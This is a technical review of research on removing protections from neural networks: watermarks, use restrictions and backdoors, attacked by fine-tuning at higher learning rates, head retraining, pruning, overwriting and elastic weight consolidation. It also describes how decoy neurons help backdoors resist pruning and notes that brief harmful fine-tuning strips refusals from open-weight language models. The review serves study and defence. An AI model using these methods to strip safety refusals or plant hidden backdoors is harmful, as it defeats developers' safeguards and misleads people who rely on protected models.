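# Can Fine-Tuning, Classifier Retraining and Pruning Remove Protections Built into a Neural Network?

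## What is protected, who attacks it, and what counts as removal

A protection is a property that the owner of a neural network deliberately trains into it and expects to persist when someone else has a copy. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network, but they can also train it further, delete parts of it or replace parts, and any of these changes may damage the protection. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many protections and many ways to remove them, and they have often disagreed about which protections survive.

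The older motive for protecting a model is commercial. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists weights, training recipes and fine-tuned versions among the assets that developers sell or license and that others can copy without paying to develop them. A newer motive is to limit misuse. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot supervise how people later use them, so any safeguard must already be built into the weights.

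### The parts of a classifier, and what fine-tuning does to them

Many of the experiments use image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers commonly split a classifier into two parts. The feature extractor, Φ, is every layer except the last and turns an input x into a vector of features. The classifier head, Ω, is the last layer and turns the features into one score per class. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, write the whole network as f(x) = Ω(Φ(x)).

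The extractor is much larger than the head. In ResNet-18, a common eighteen-layer classifier, the extractor holds about 11 million weights, while a head for ten classes holds about 5,000. An attacker can therefore replace the head with little computation and keep nearly everything the network has learned about pictures.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the existing weights. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as a given weight changes, and in the simplest case applies this rule to every weight:

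new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Owners usually begin training with a high rate and lower it in stages. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained their watermarked models at 0.1, cut the rate tenfold at intervals, and then ran their removal attacks at the final, lowest rate, 0.001. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *REFIT*, attributed much of the apparent robustness of early watermarks to that choice, and attacked at rates such as 0.05. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) still uses the low rate, reporting 100% detection of its watermark after fine-tuning at 0.001. That result alone does not show whether the watermark would survive fine-tuning at 0.05, a rate fifty times higher.

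### Watermarks, use restrictions and safety protections

A watermark proves who owns a model. Some watermarks are strings of bits that the owner reads out of the weights, and others show up in the model's answers. Adi and colleagues used the second kind. They took 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class, such as "automobile", and trained a classifier on them along with the ordinary training data. These secret images and their assigned labels are called a trigger set. To check a suspicious copy, the owner feeds it the secret images and counts how many of its answers match the assigned labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model matched all 100 labels, and a model trained without the trigger set matched 7. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without it.

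A use restriction makes a model work on authorised data (the source domain) and fail on other data (the target domain). In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a digit reader to work on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and fail on USPS, a set of digits from scanned envelopes. An ordinary network trained on MNIST read 98.9% of the MNIST digits and 86.4% of the USPS digits correctly. With the restriction, accuracy was 97.9% on MNIST and 14.5% on USPS, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Their method, non-transferable learning (NTL), works partly by increasing the difference between the network's features for the two domains. They suggest that a company could use it to make a recommendation system trained on adults' data fail for teenagers.

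Safety protections limit what a language model will do for someone with bad intentions. The usual protection is refusal, as when a model declines to help a user build a weapon. Developers can also limit what the model knows, either by keeping dangerous material out of its training data or by training the model to lose that knowledge. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident.

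These categories share techniques. NTL becomes a watermark when the target domain consists of ordinary images with a faint secret patch, because the model can then be identified by its failure on patched images. Hong and colleagues note that refusal also fits the NTL scheme, with harmless requests as the source domain and harmful ones as the target.

### What the attacker holds

The attacker considered here has the model's weights. Someone who can only send queries to a model on the owner's server cannot fine-tune or prune it, and has to train an imitation on its answers instead.

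Attackers differ most in the data they have. Adi and colleagues gave their attacker as many training examples as the owner had used, and as many passes through them. Chen and colleagues objected that someone with that much data has little reason to steal a model, since they could train a good one themselves and avoid the legal risk. Their own attacker often has only a fifth of the training set and knows neither the secret images nor the type of watermark, but can download unlabelled pictures from the internet and label them with the stolen model. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes against a large set of attacks. Its attacker has labels for at most a third of the data and knows which scheme the owner chose, but not its settings.

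Whether the attacker has examples from the forbidden (target) domain matters a great deal when the protection is a use restriction. Hong and colleagues test attackers who have only source data, labelled target data, or unlabelled target data, in each case a tenth of the amount in the training set. They regard labelled target data as a strong assumption. Unlabelled target data is a much weaker one, because someone who wants to use a model on envelopes, for example, presumably has some envelopes to supply as data.

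The last resource is computing power, which lets an attacker train for longer and make repeated attempts. Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, varying the learning rate among other things, and keep the most damaging result that leaves the model useful. A single run at one setting is much weaker evidence that a protection holds.

The table gives the main attacks, with the abbreviations common in the literature.

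| Attack | Abbreviation | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | FTAL | Every layer, starting from the existing weights |
| Head-only retraining | RTLL | Only the head, which restarts from random values; the extractor stays frozen |
| Head reset with full retraining | RTAL | Every layer; the head restarts from random values and the extractor from its existing weights |
| Elastic weight consolidation | EWC | Every layer, with a penalty that holds weights important to the main task near their old values |
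| Pruning | none | A chosen share of the weights or neurons, which the attacker sets to zero |
| Overwriting | none | The weights that shift when the attacker trains in a second watermark with a different secret |

Attackers can combine these methods. Fine-pruning, for example, first removes neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, on the assumption that they carry the hidden behaviour, and then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy.

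Replacing the head complicates the owner's check. If the attacker has given the model a new list of classes, that list may not include the trigger set's labels. Adi and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, therefore put the original head back on the altered extractor before counting matches. This count measures what the extractor has retained, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to perform the test.

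### Protection left and utility left

An attack counts as removal only if it eliminates most of the protection while preserving most of the model's utility. The second condition is needed because setting every weight to zero would remove any watermark but also leave the model unable to classify anything. *RandMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for general-purpose vision models, includes both conditions in the attacker's goal.

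Researchers define removal differently. Lukas and colleagues require the match rate to fall below the owner's threshold while test accuracy drops by no more than five percentage points. Hossain and colleagues measure what is left of a safety protection with StrongREJECT, which scores a model's answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they are. They measure utility with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and count only attacks that lower the score by at most 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 40% may fall to 36%. They set this limit because some attacked models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous.

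For a use restriction, the two numbers are accuracy on the target domain and accuracy on the source domain. Hong and colleagues also combine them into one score, the average of source accuracy and target error, which can mislead. In one of their runs, full fine-tuning on target data took the NTL model from 83.9% on the source and 9.9% on the target to 13.9% and 17.6%. This left the attacker with a model that is nearly useless on both domains, but the combined score fell from 87.0 to 48.2, as if the protection had been broken. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem for this group of attacks by ranking them on target accuracy. That is the sensible measure for an attacker who only wants the target domain, because it also measures the model's utility to them.

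Anyone with enough data and computing power can train a new model without a watermark. Adi and colleagues do not count this as removal in their formal definition. Suppose a procedure removes the watermark from a stolen model and returns an accurate model within a certain time. If it could return an equally accurate model in the same time from any starting weights, however bad, then the stolen weights contributed nothing and the procedure has only trained a new model.

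Lukas and colleagues compare an attack's running time with the time needed to train from scratch, which on a single graphics processor was about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They call an attack fast if it needs less than a quarter of that time and slow if it needs more than three quarters, but they still count slow attacks as successful. Even a slow attack could be worth running, because an attacker with a fifth of the data may be unable to match the owner's accuracy from scratch however long they train. Chen and colleagues therefore train a fresh model on exactly the attacker's data and compare accuracies, which seems the fairer test when data is the scarce resource.

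### How an owner sets the decision threshold

"Little of the protection remains" needs a number, and for a trigger set with random labels the owner can calculate it. Take 100 trigger images and ten classes. A model that has never seen the trigger set matches each random label with probability 1/10. The labels are independent of one another, so the number of matches X follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The 7 matches that Adi and colleagues found in their unmarked model are what one would expect. The chance of more than 20 matches is

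P(X > 20) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100 − k), summed from k = 21 to k = 100, ≈ 0.0008

or about one in 1,240. C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images match. The owner picks a tolerable rate of false accusation and reads off the threshold:

| The owner claims the model if matches exceed | Chance that an unmarked model passes |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.08% |
| 27 | about 1 in 2.9 million |

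An owner who screens 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly claim about 40 of them with a threshold of 15, and about one with a threshold of 20. The attacker has to reduce the number of matches from 100 to the threshold or below. With a threshold of 20, an attack that leaves 30 matches fails, even though it has removed the other 70.

The calculation holds only if the owner fixed the images and labels before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise the owner could search for 100 images that happen to match. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, a sealed record that nobody can alter later. Their formal test is far stricter than the thresholds above because it requires nearly all the assigned labels to match, which makes false claims rarer but removal easier. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) measured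 the same trade-off in a network that classifies graphs. Raising the threshold reduced false matches but missed more genuine marks.

Lukas and colleagues instead estimate the threshold from unmarked models. They tested 100 random trigger sets on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models, fitted a normal curve to the match rates and accepted a 5% false-match rate. This gave a threshold of 15.04% for the watermark of Adi and colleagues, close to the binomial figure. The normal curve works less well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The threshold there is 0.66%, so one match in 100 is enough to claim ownership of a model, and an unmarked model guessing at random would get at least one match about 9.5% of the time.

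Chen and colleagues trained ten unmarked models and set the threshold high enough that none of them passed. On CIFAR-10, that threshold was 20% for most watermarks. For random labels, the binomial sum independently supports that figure. Ten models alone would be thin evidence, because ten clean results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-match rate as high as 26%. That weakness matters for watermarks whose labels are not random, such as adversarial frontier stitching, which uses slightly distorted images with their true labels. An unmarked model that classifies well gets many of those images right. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for this scheme at 58%, so a model can give the owner's answer on more than half of the secret images and still count as unmarked.

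## 2017 to 2018: the first watermarks appear to survive fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

The researchers who proposed the first neural-network watermarks also ran the first attacks to remove them. They hid the watermarks in three places: the weights, the model's answers to secret images, and the values that the layers compute for a given input. Most of the attacks failed, and by the end of 2018 it seemed that an ordinary thief could not remove a watermark by training or pruning the model.

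### How the first watermarks were embedded

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a string of bits into the weights of one convolutional layer, which is a layer that slides small filters across the picture. Anyone can shuffle the filters without changing the network's output, as long as they reorder the next layer to match. The owner therefore averages the weights over all the filters first, which leaves a list of M numbers, w. The secret key is a table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies the averaged weights by row j and adds up the results:

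bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The simplest way to embed the bits would be to edit the weights of a finished network. Uchida and colleagues tried this. A gentle edit left 32% of the bits wrong, and an edit strong enough to correct all of them raised the test error from 8.0% to 10.6%. They therefore embedded the bits during training, by adding a penalty to the error that the training algorithm reduces:

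total error = error on the task + λ × penalty

penalty = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ))

The penalty for a bit is large when its sum lies on the wrong side of zero and approaches zero as the sum moves further onto the correct side. The factor λ, set to 0.01, scales the penalty. A large network can do its task about equally well with many sets of weights, and the penalty steers training towards a set that also carries the bits. With 256 bits in a layer where M was 576, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the watermark.

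Adi and colleagues put their watermark in the model's answers instead, using the trigger set of 100 abstract images. They added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones, so each pass through the data included each trigger image about ten times and each ordinary photograph once. They compared a model trained with the trigger images from the first step with one trained normally to completion and then trained further with the trigger images mixed in. Both models gave the assigned label for all 100 trigger images. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, either method lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

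*DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) puts a watermark in activations, the values that a layer computes for a particular input. The owner picks a class, averages a layer's activations over images of that class, and reads bits from the average with a secret random table, much as Uchida and colleagues did with weights. A second mark, for models that the owner can only query, consists of 20 or 30 random images with random labels. The features of these images fall in regions that the training data rarely reach. Rouhani and colleagues generated twenty times as many candidates as they needed and kept only the images to which the marked model gave the assigned label and the unmarked model did not.

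### Fine-tuning

Uchida and colleagues tested fine-tuning by training a marked network and then training it again without the penalty. In one test, both rounds used CIFAR-10. In another, the first round used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and the second used CIFAR-10. All 256 bits were still correct after both tests.

The penalty indicates how far the bits were from flipping. In the CIFAR-10 test, the average penalty per bit rose from 0.00048 to 0.00087. By the formula above, the corresponding sum fell from about 7.6 to 7.1, and a bit flips only when its sum crosses zero. Ordinary training does not specifically push the sums toward zero, because the error on photographs does not depend on the secret table. The learning rate may not have been especially low. Uchida and colleagues restarted it at 0.1 when they embedded a mark by fine-tuning in other experiments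 in the same paper. If they did the same here, this attack was more serious than the later ones.

Adi and colleagues tested four procedures. In the mildest, FTLL, the attacker freezes the extractor and continues to train the existing head. FTAL continues to train the whole network. RTLL and RTAL first replace the head with a random one, as someone would when adapting the model to a new list of classes. RTLL then trains only the new head, while RTAL trains the whole network. All four used the low learning rate with which the owner had finished training.

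A watermark present from the start of training kept roughly its full trigger accuracy under all four procedures, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A watermark added to a finished model survived less well, and on CIFAR-100 most of it disappeared when the attacker reset the head and retrained every layer. Both kinds of model had almost the same test accuracy after the attacks, so unequal damage to the models does not explain the difference.

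The mark survived retraining of the head alone, even though the new head learned only from ordinary photographs. That head could still give a trigger image its assigned label, such as "automobile", only if the frozen extractor already placed the image's features near those of real automobiles. Adi and colleagues suspected something similar, that the model stores the trigger set close to the ordinary training data.

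Adi and colleagues did not establish why early marks last longer than late ones, but a later experiment suggests a reason. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned marked models until the marks weakened, then retrained them on the owner's original data without trigger images. Trigger accuracy recovered, sometimes to 100%, if fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far. Their explanation is that the original training settled at a low point of the error, and that training on the same data pulls the model back there. For a model marked from the start, that low point includes the watermark. A model marked later began at a low point without one, so further training on ordinary data may pull it away from the mark. This explanation of the difference between early and late marks is an inference from Ngo and colleagues' results,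 but it fits the pattern Adi and colleagues saw.

Rouhani and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 200 passes and detected their watermark every time. The result is weaker for MNIST and the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, because the mark in the activations was only four bits long and a random guess would match it one time in sixteen. The larger CIFAR-10 network, with 128 bits and no errors, is much better evidence. The smaller CIFAR-10 network's accuracy also fell from 80.7% to 59.9% under the attack, so it would no longer have been worth stealing. They wrote that an attacker who used a high learning rate would badly damage the model, but they ran all their fine-tuning attacks at the final rate of the original training.

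### Moving the model to a new task

Adi and colleagues also tested what happens when a thief adapts the model to a different task. They took models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the head and retrained every layer for 20 passes over STL-10, another photo dataset.

To read the watermark after an attack, Adi and colleagues put the original head, Ω, back on the altered extractor, Φ′, and counted the trigger images x for which Ω(Φ′(x)) was the assigned label. This works only if the extractor's features are still close to those the original head was trained on. They reported this test only for attacks that retrain every layer, because if an attack changes only the head, putting the original head back restores the original model exactly.

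| Original data | New data | Test accuracy on the new data | Trigger labels still matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.9% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 24% |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would match only 0.1 labels on average, so even the 24 matches in the last row are overwhelming statistical evidence of ownership, as are 72 and 62. None of the three would pass Adi and colleagues' formal test, which requires a near-perfect match. Whether the watermark survived the move depends on which of these tests a court or an arbitrator would accept.

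### Overwriting

An attacker who embeds a second watermark may erase the first. Even if the first survives, the attacker can point to their own watermark to dispute who owns the model.

A watermark in the weights is vulnerable to overwriting because the attacker's watermark depends on the same numbers. Each bit requires one weighted sum of w to fall on a particular side of zero. The 576 numbers can satisfy 256 such conditions with plenty of freedom left, but when the attacker adds hundreds more, training shifts the numbers to meet the new conditions and disturbs the old sums. In a preliminary test, Uchida and colleagues found that a second 256-bit mark caused errors in 30.9% of the original bits in the smallest layer they tried. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues repeated the test with longer second marks in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The table shows the percentage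 of the original 256 bits that came out wrong. The mark is gone when this reaches 50%, the error rate expected from random guessing.

| Length of the second mark | Layer with M = 576 | Layer with M = 1,152 | Layer with M = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 30.9% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41.0% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| 1,024 bits | 51.1% | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| 2,048 bits | 52.7% | 50.7% | 35.5% |

In the two larger layers, the test error after overwriting was between 7.4% and 8.0%, so the attacker still had a good model. Nagai and colleagues conceded that overwriting destroys the original watermark. Their attacker knew which layer held it, and they noted that an attacker who didn't know could watermark every layer, though this would take much more computation.

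Adi and colleagues reported a more favourable result for trigger sets. They took a model trained from the start with one trigger set and embedded a second set of 100 images, training on it for as many passes as on the first. They then fine-tuned every layer of some copies. In others, they reset the head and then retrained every layer. Accuracy on the original trigger set improved slightly, while accuracy on the new set fell sharply. The real owner could therefore win a dispute by fine-tuning the model and showing that the original mark lasted longer. The slight improvement is consistent with the later finding by Ngo and colleagues that training on the original data can restore a weakened mark.

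Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) found the opposite ordering when they repeated the test in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. They matched the number of passes and followed the second mark with ten passes of fine-tuning. On three image tasks, including CIFAR-10, the attacker's mark kept about 82% of its labels and the owner's only 57%. Their CIFAR-10 model was less accurate than the one Adi and colleagues used (about 85% against 94%), so differences in the network or its training may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, an owner could not rely on the older mark outlasting the newer one.

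Rouhani and colleagues also reported that their watermark survived overwriting, but the margin was narrow for the version that uses secret images. With 20 images, the owner claims the model if fewer than 13 answers are wrong. An unmarked model would pass that test by chance about once in 2,400 attempts. After overwriting, the number of wrong answers averaged between 8.3 and 9.2 over several runs, depending on the network, so the attack had removed more than 40% of the mark. Individual runs may have come closer to the threshold.

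The bits in the activations did better, with no errors. Rouhani and colleagues compared this with error rates of 31% to 53% for the method of Uchida and colleagues, and described the attacks as using one to four times as many bits as there were weights or activations. But the error rates for the older method are identical to those in the first column of the table above, where the true ratio runs from 0.44 to 3.6. The comparison is therefore less exact than it appears, although zero errors is still a clear improvement.

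### Pruning

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, usually by setting the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Uchida and colleagues did this to the layer that held their watermark. Every bit was still correct after they removed 65% of the weights, and only two of 256 were wrong after they removed 80%. The bits survived because the owner reads them from sums to which small weights contribute little. Rouhani and colleagues pruned by the same rule and then fine-tuned the weights that remained. On their larger CIFAR-10 network, the bits in the activations survived pruning of up to 80%. Their secret images survived only up to 60% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10.

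An attacker can choose more carefully which neurons to prune. A trigger set works like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a malicious trainer plants in a model and later activates with a special input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to misread any sign with a small sticker on it. They found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the sticker was present.

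This hidden behaviour also survived when the classifier was replaced. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers, reset the three layers after them to random weights and trained those three on clean Swedish signs. The new detector classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with stickers. A detector built the same way from a network without the hidden behaviour scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that detected stickers were in the convolutional layers, and they still responded after the retraining.

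Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned the discovery of these neurons into a removal method. The person who prunes here is an honest user trying to get rid of someone else's backdoor, but a thief could do the same to a watermark. The method has four steps:

1. Run ordinary inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
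2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which Liu and colleagues put at 4%.

Pruning first removes neurons that nothing activates, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that only the backdoor uses, so the hidden behaviour disappears while accuracy stays the same. When it reaches neurons that ordinary inputs need, accuracy begins to fall and the user stops. Liu and colleagues tested backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, using a pair of sunglasses, a pattern of noise and a sticker respectively as triggers. The backdoors' success rates fell sharply once the user had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. Pruning cut the rates from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35%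 for traffic signs.

Someone who expects this attack can prepare for it. Liu and colleagues worked out how:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Remove the neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.
3. Train the smaller network on both the ordinary data and the hidden behaviour, so that the same neurons have to handle both. If there are too few neurons for this, put some back.
4. Restore the rest of the removed neurons, but lower their biases, the constants added to their inputs, so that they stay inactive.

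The restored neurons are decoys. Pruning the least active neurons removes the decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact. Pruning the face recogniser prepared this way did not disable the backdoor until accuracy on ordinary faces had dropped below 23%.

Fine-tuning has a different weakness. The networks in these tests use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. While a neuron outputs zero, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the error, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training leaves them unchanged. If only the trigger activates a neuron, fine-tuning on ordinary data cannot change the weights that feed it, which is why fine-tuning alone can fail against a standard backdoor. The decoys create a new problem for the person who plants the backdoor, because they force the hidden behaviour into neurons that ordinary inputs do activate, and fine-tuning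 can change the weights that feed those neurons.

Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the network and then fine-tuned it. Pruning removes the inactive neurons, and fine-tuning changes the active ones and recovers lost accuracy. The table gives the success rate of each backdoor. For traffic signs, any wrong answer counts as a success, so the rate is the proportional drop in accuracy that the sticker causes.

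| Network | How the backdoor was planted | Before removal | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Standard | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

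The combined method never reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the fine-tuning took minutes. The explanation does not fit every result. Liu and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning alone works as well as the combination against a backdoor with decoys, but for speech, the backdoor's success rate was 52% after fine-tuning alone and zero after the combination. If pruning had removed only decoys in that case, it should not have made so much difference. They did not rule out that a more determined opponent could design a backdoor to survive both steps.

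### What researchers believed in 2018

Researchers commonly believed that fine-tuning did not remove watermarks, and that pruning removed them only when it also ruined the model. Overwriting clearly defeated watermark bits embedded in the weights, but Adi and colleagues and Rouhani and colleagues both believed that their own marks withstood it.

Chen and colleagues later blamed a low learning rate for the watermarks' apparent robustness to fine-tuning. Adi and colleagues and Rouhani and colleagues had both fine-tuned at the low final rate of the original training. The attackers in these tests looked strong because they had as much data as the owner, but more data and more passes help little when each step changes the weights so slightly.

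The belief that watermarks survive pruning rested on attacks that removed the smallest weights, regardless of what they did. In the same year, Liu and colleagues used a more selective method that removed some backdoors completely, but they tested it only on malicious backdoors, not watermarks. Those results did not necessarily carry over to watermarks. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, noted that marks made from unrelated images or noise tended to escape existing methods of backdoor removal. They built a stronger attack that reconstructs likely triggers, resets the neurons that respond to them and retrains the network. Every trigger-based watermark they tested was significantly weaker than its inventors had claimed.

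## 2019 to 2021: higher learning rates and elastic weight consolidation remove watermarks

In 2019 Chen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning attack of Adi and colleagues with a higher learning rate, and the watermark faded. This ended the belief, held for about a year, that watermarks survive fine-tuning. The higher rate also damaged the stolen model when the attacker had little data, so most of Chen and colleagues' method, REFIT, is designed to limit that damage.

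### Raising the learning rate

Chen and colleagues embedded the trigger set of abstract images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, then fine-tuned all the layers. They started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and doubled it every 20 passes through the data, because Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned for 20 passes. Almost nothing had changed after about 140 passes, when the rate was near 0.001, the rate used in earlier work. The effect became noticeable around 0.005, but the watermark weakened enough to defeat the owner's claim only at a still higher rate.

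After each doubling, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped and then recovered over the next 20 passes, while accuracy on the trigger set kept falling. Training on the attacker's photographs restores correct answers on photographs, but the attacker's data includes no trigger images that would restore the trigger labels. An attacker who has never seen the trigger set can use this pattern to choose a learning rate high enough to visibly reduce accuracy on photographs in the first few steps, but low enough that it recovers. At an extremely high rate, the attacker would in effect be training a new model.

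The main experiments started at learning rates such as 0.05 and lowered the rate by a tenth every 500 steps. An attacker with 80% of the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set removed all four types of watermark tested, and the resulting models were slightly more accurate than the marked ones. The older fine-tuning recipes left more than 95% of the trigger labels in place.

The recovery that Ngo and colleagues saw when they retrained weakened models may not extend to this attack. They fine-tuned at learning rates of at most 0.001, and recovery was already less consistent at 0.001 than at 0.0001.

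### Catastrophic forgetting and its cost

A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often abruptly forgets the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explained that this happens because training on the new task changes weights that the old one depended on. Forgetting is normally a problem, but an attacker trying to remove a watermark wants it to happen. A watermarked model has learned two tasks, classifying photographs and memorising the trigger set, and the attacker's data covers only the first.

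When an attacker has few photographs, fine-tuning at a high learning rate makes the model forget part of its original task as well as the watermark. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 training set, it lowered test accuracy by about five percentage points for two of the four watermark types and by nearly six for another. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a way to make the model forget the watermark while retaining the original task.

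### How elastic weight consolidation works

Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) so that a network could learn task B without losing task A. They start from probability. Training on a set of data amounts to looking for the most probable weights θ given that data. When the data consists of two independent parts, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

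The first term on the right is the error on task B with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything the network needs to remember about task A is therefore in the middle term, log p(θ | A). Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates the distribution with a bell curve centred on the old weights, θ*, with a separate width for each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so the error to minimise becomes

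total error = error on task B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The factor λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ measures how important weight i is to the old task:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over inputs x from the old task and over labels y drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. A weight has a large F if a small change in it strongly affects those predictions. Near a minimum of the error, F equals the curvature, which is how steeply the error rises as the weight moves away from its old value.

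These values form the diagonal of a table called the Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, the full table would have about 120 trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which makes the calculation practical but ignores cases where a change in one weight could compensate for a change in another.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. They trained a network on a series of digit-reading tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. When all the springs were equally stiff, the network remembered the old task fairly well but could not learn the new one properly. With EWC, it learned the new task and still remembered the old one.

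### What EWC does for the attacker

In REFIT, the old and new tasks are both classifying photographs. Chen and colleagues want to preserve the network's ability to do this, but not its responses to the trigger set, which the owner trained into it at the same time. Their attacker does not have the owner's data and estimates F from whatever clean labelled photographs are available. A weight that matters only for the trigger images therefore gets a value near zero, and the penalty barely restricts changes to it. Computing F from all the owner's data, including the trigger images, would make the penalty protect the watermark too.

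A small example shows the effect. Suppose two weights both start at 0, and the error during fine-tuning pulls each of them towards 1 with a curvature of 1. The first weight matters for photographs and has an importance F of 1. The second matters mainly for the watermark, and its F, estimated from clean photographs, is 0.01. The penalty strength λ is 10. For each weight w, the total error is

½(w − 1)² + ½ × 10 × F × w²

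Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1/(1 + 10F). The photograph weight moves by 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09, and the watermark weight moves by 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91.

Without the penalty, both weights would have moved the full distance of 1. EWC therefore slightly slows the watermark's removal, which comes from the high learning rate, but it preserves the model's utility. If both weights had an importance of 1, each would move only 0.09 and the watermark would probably survive.

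In real networks, photographs and trigger images can depend on the same weights. The penalty then protects both, and a large λ may preserve the watermark. The best λ in REFIT ranged from about 2 to 20,000, depending on the dataset and the watermark. Researchers later tried EWC against non-transferable learning, where the same concern arises.

Chen and colleagues estimated F from 10,000 draws, with replacement, from the attacker's labelled images, or 40,000 for ImageNet32, a low-resolution version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, even 100 draws raised test accuracy by about a percentage point over fine-tuning alone. They rescaled the values of F so that the largest was 1, then capped them at 1/(λ × learning rate). Without the cap, a single step could pull an important weight back past its old value, and training could become unstable.

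### How reliable the importance estimates are

Different programs compute F differently, which affects the results. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. Average accuracy after the last task was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation of F, and 83.4% with a common shortcut that adds up the gradients of many images before squaring them. On a similar test with handwritten digits, the versions reached nearly the same best accuracy, but the shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. Someone who copied a value of λ from REFIT into a different program could therefore get a penalty far too weak or too strong. The inconsistency remained in 2026, when *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* listed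 four different quantities named "Fisher" in code.

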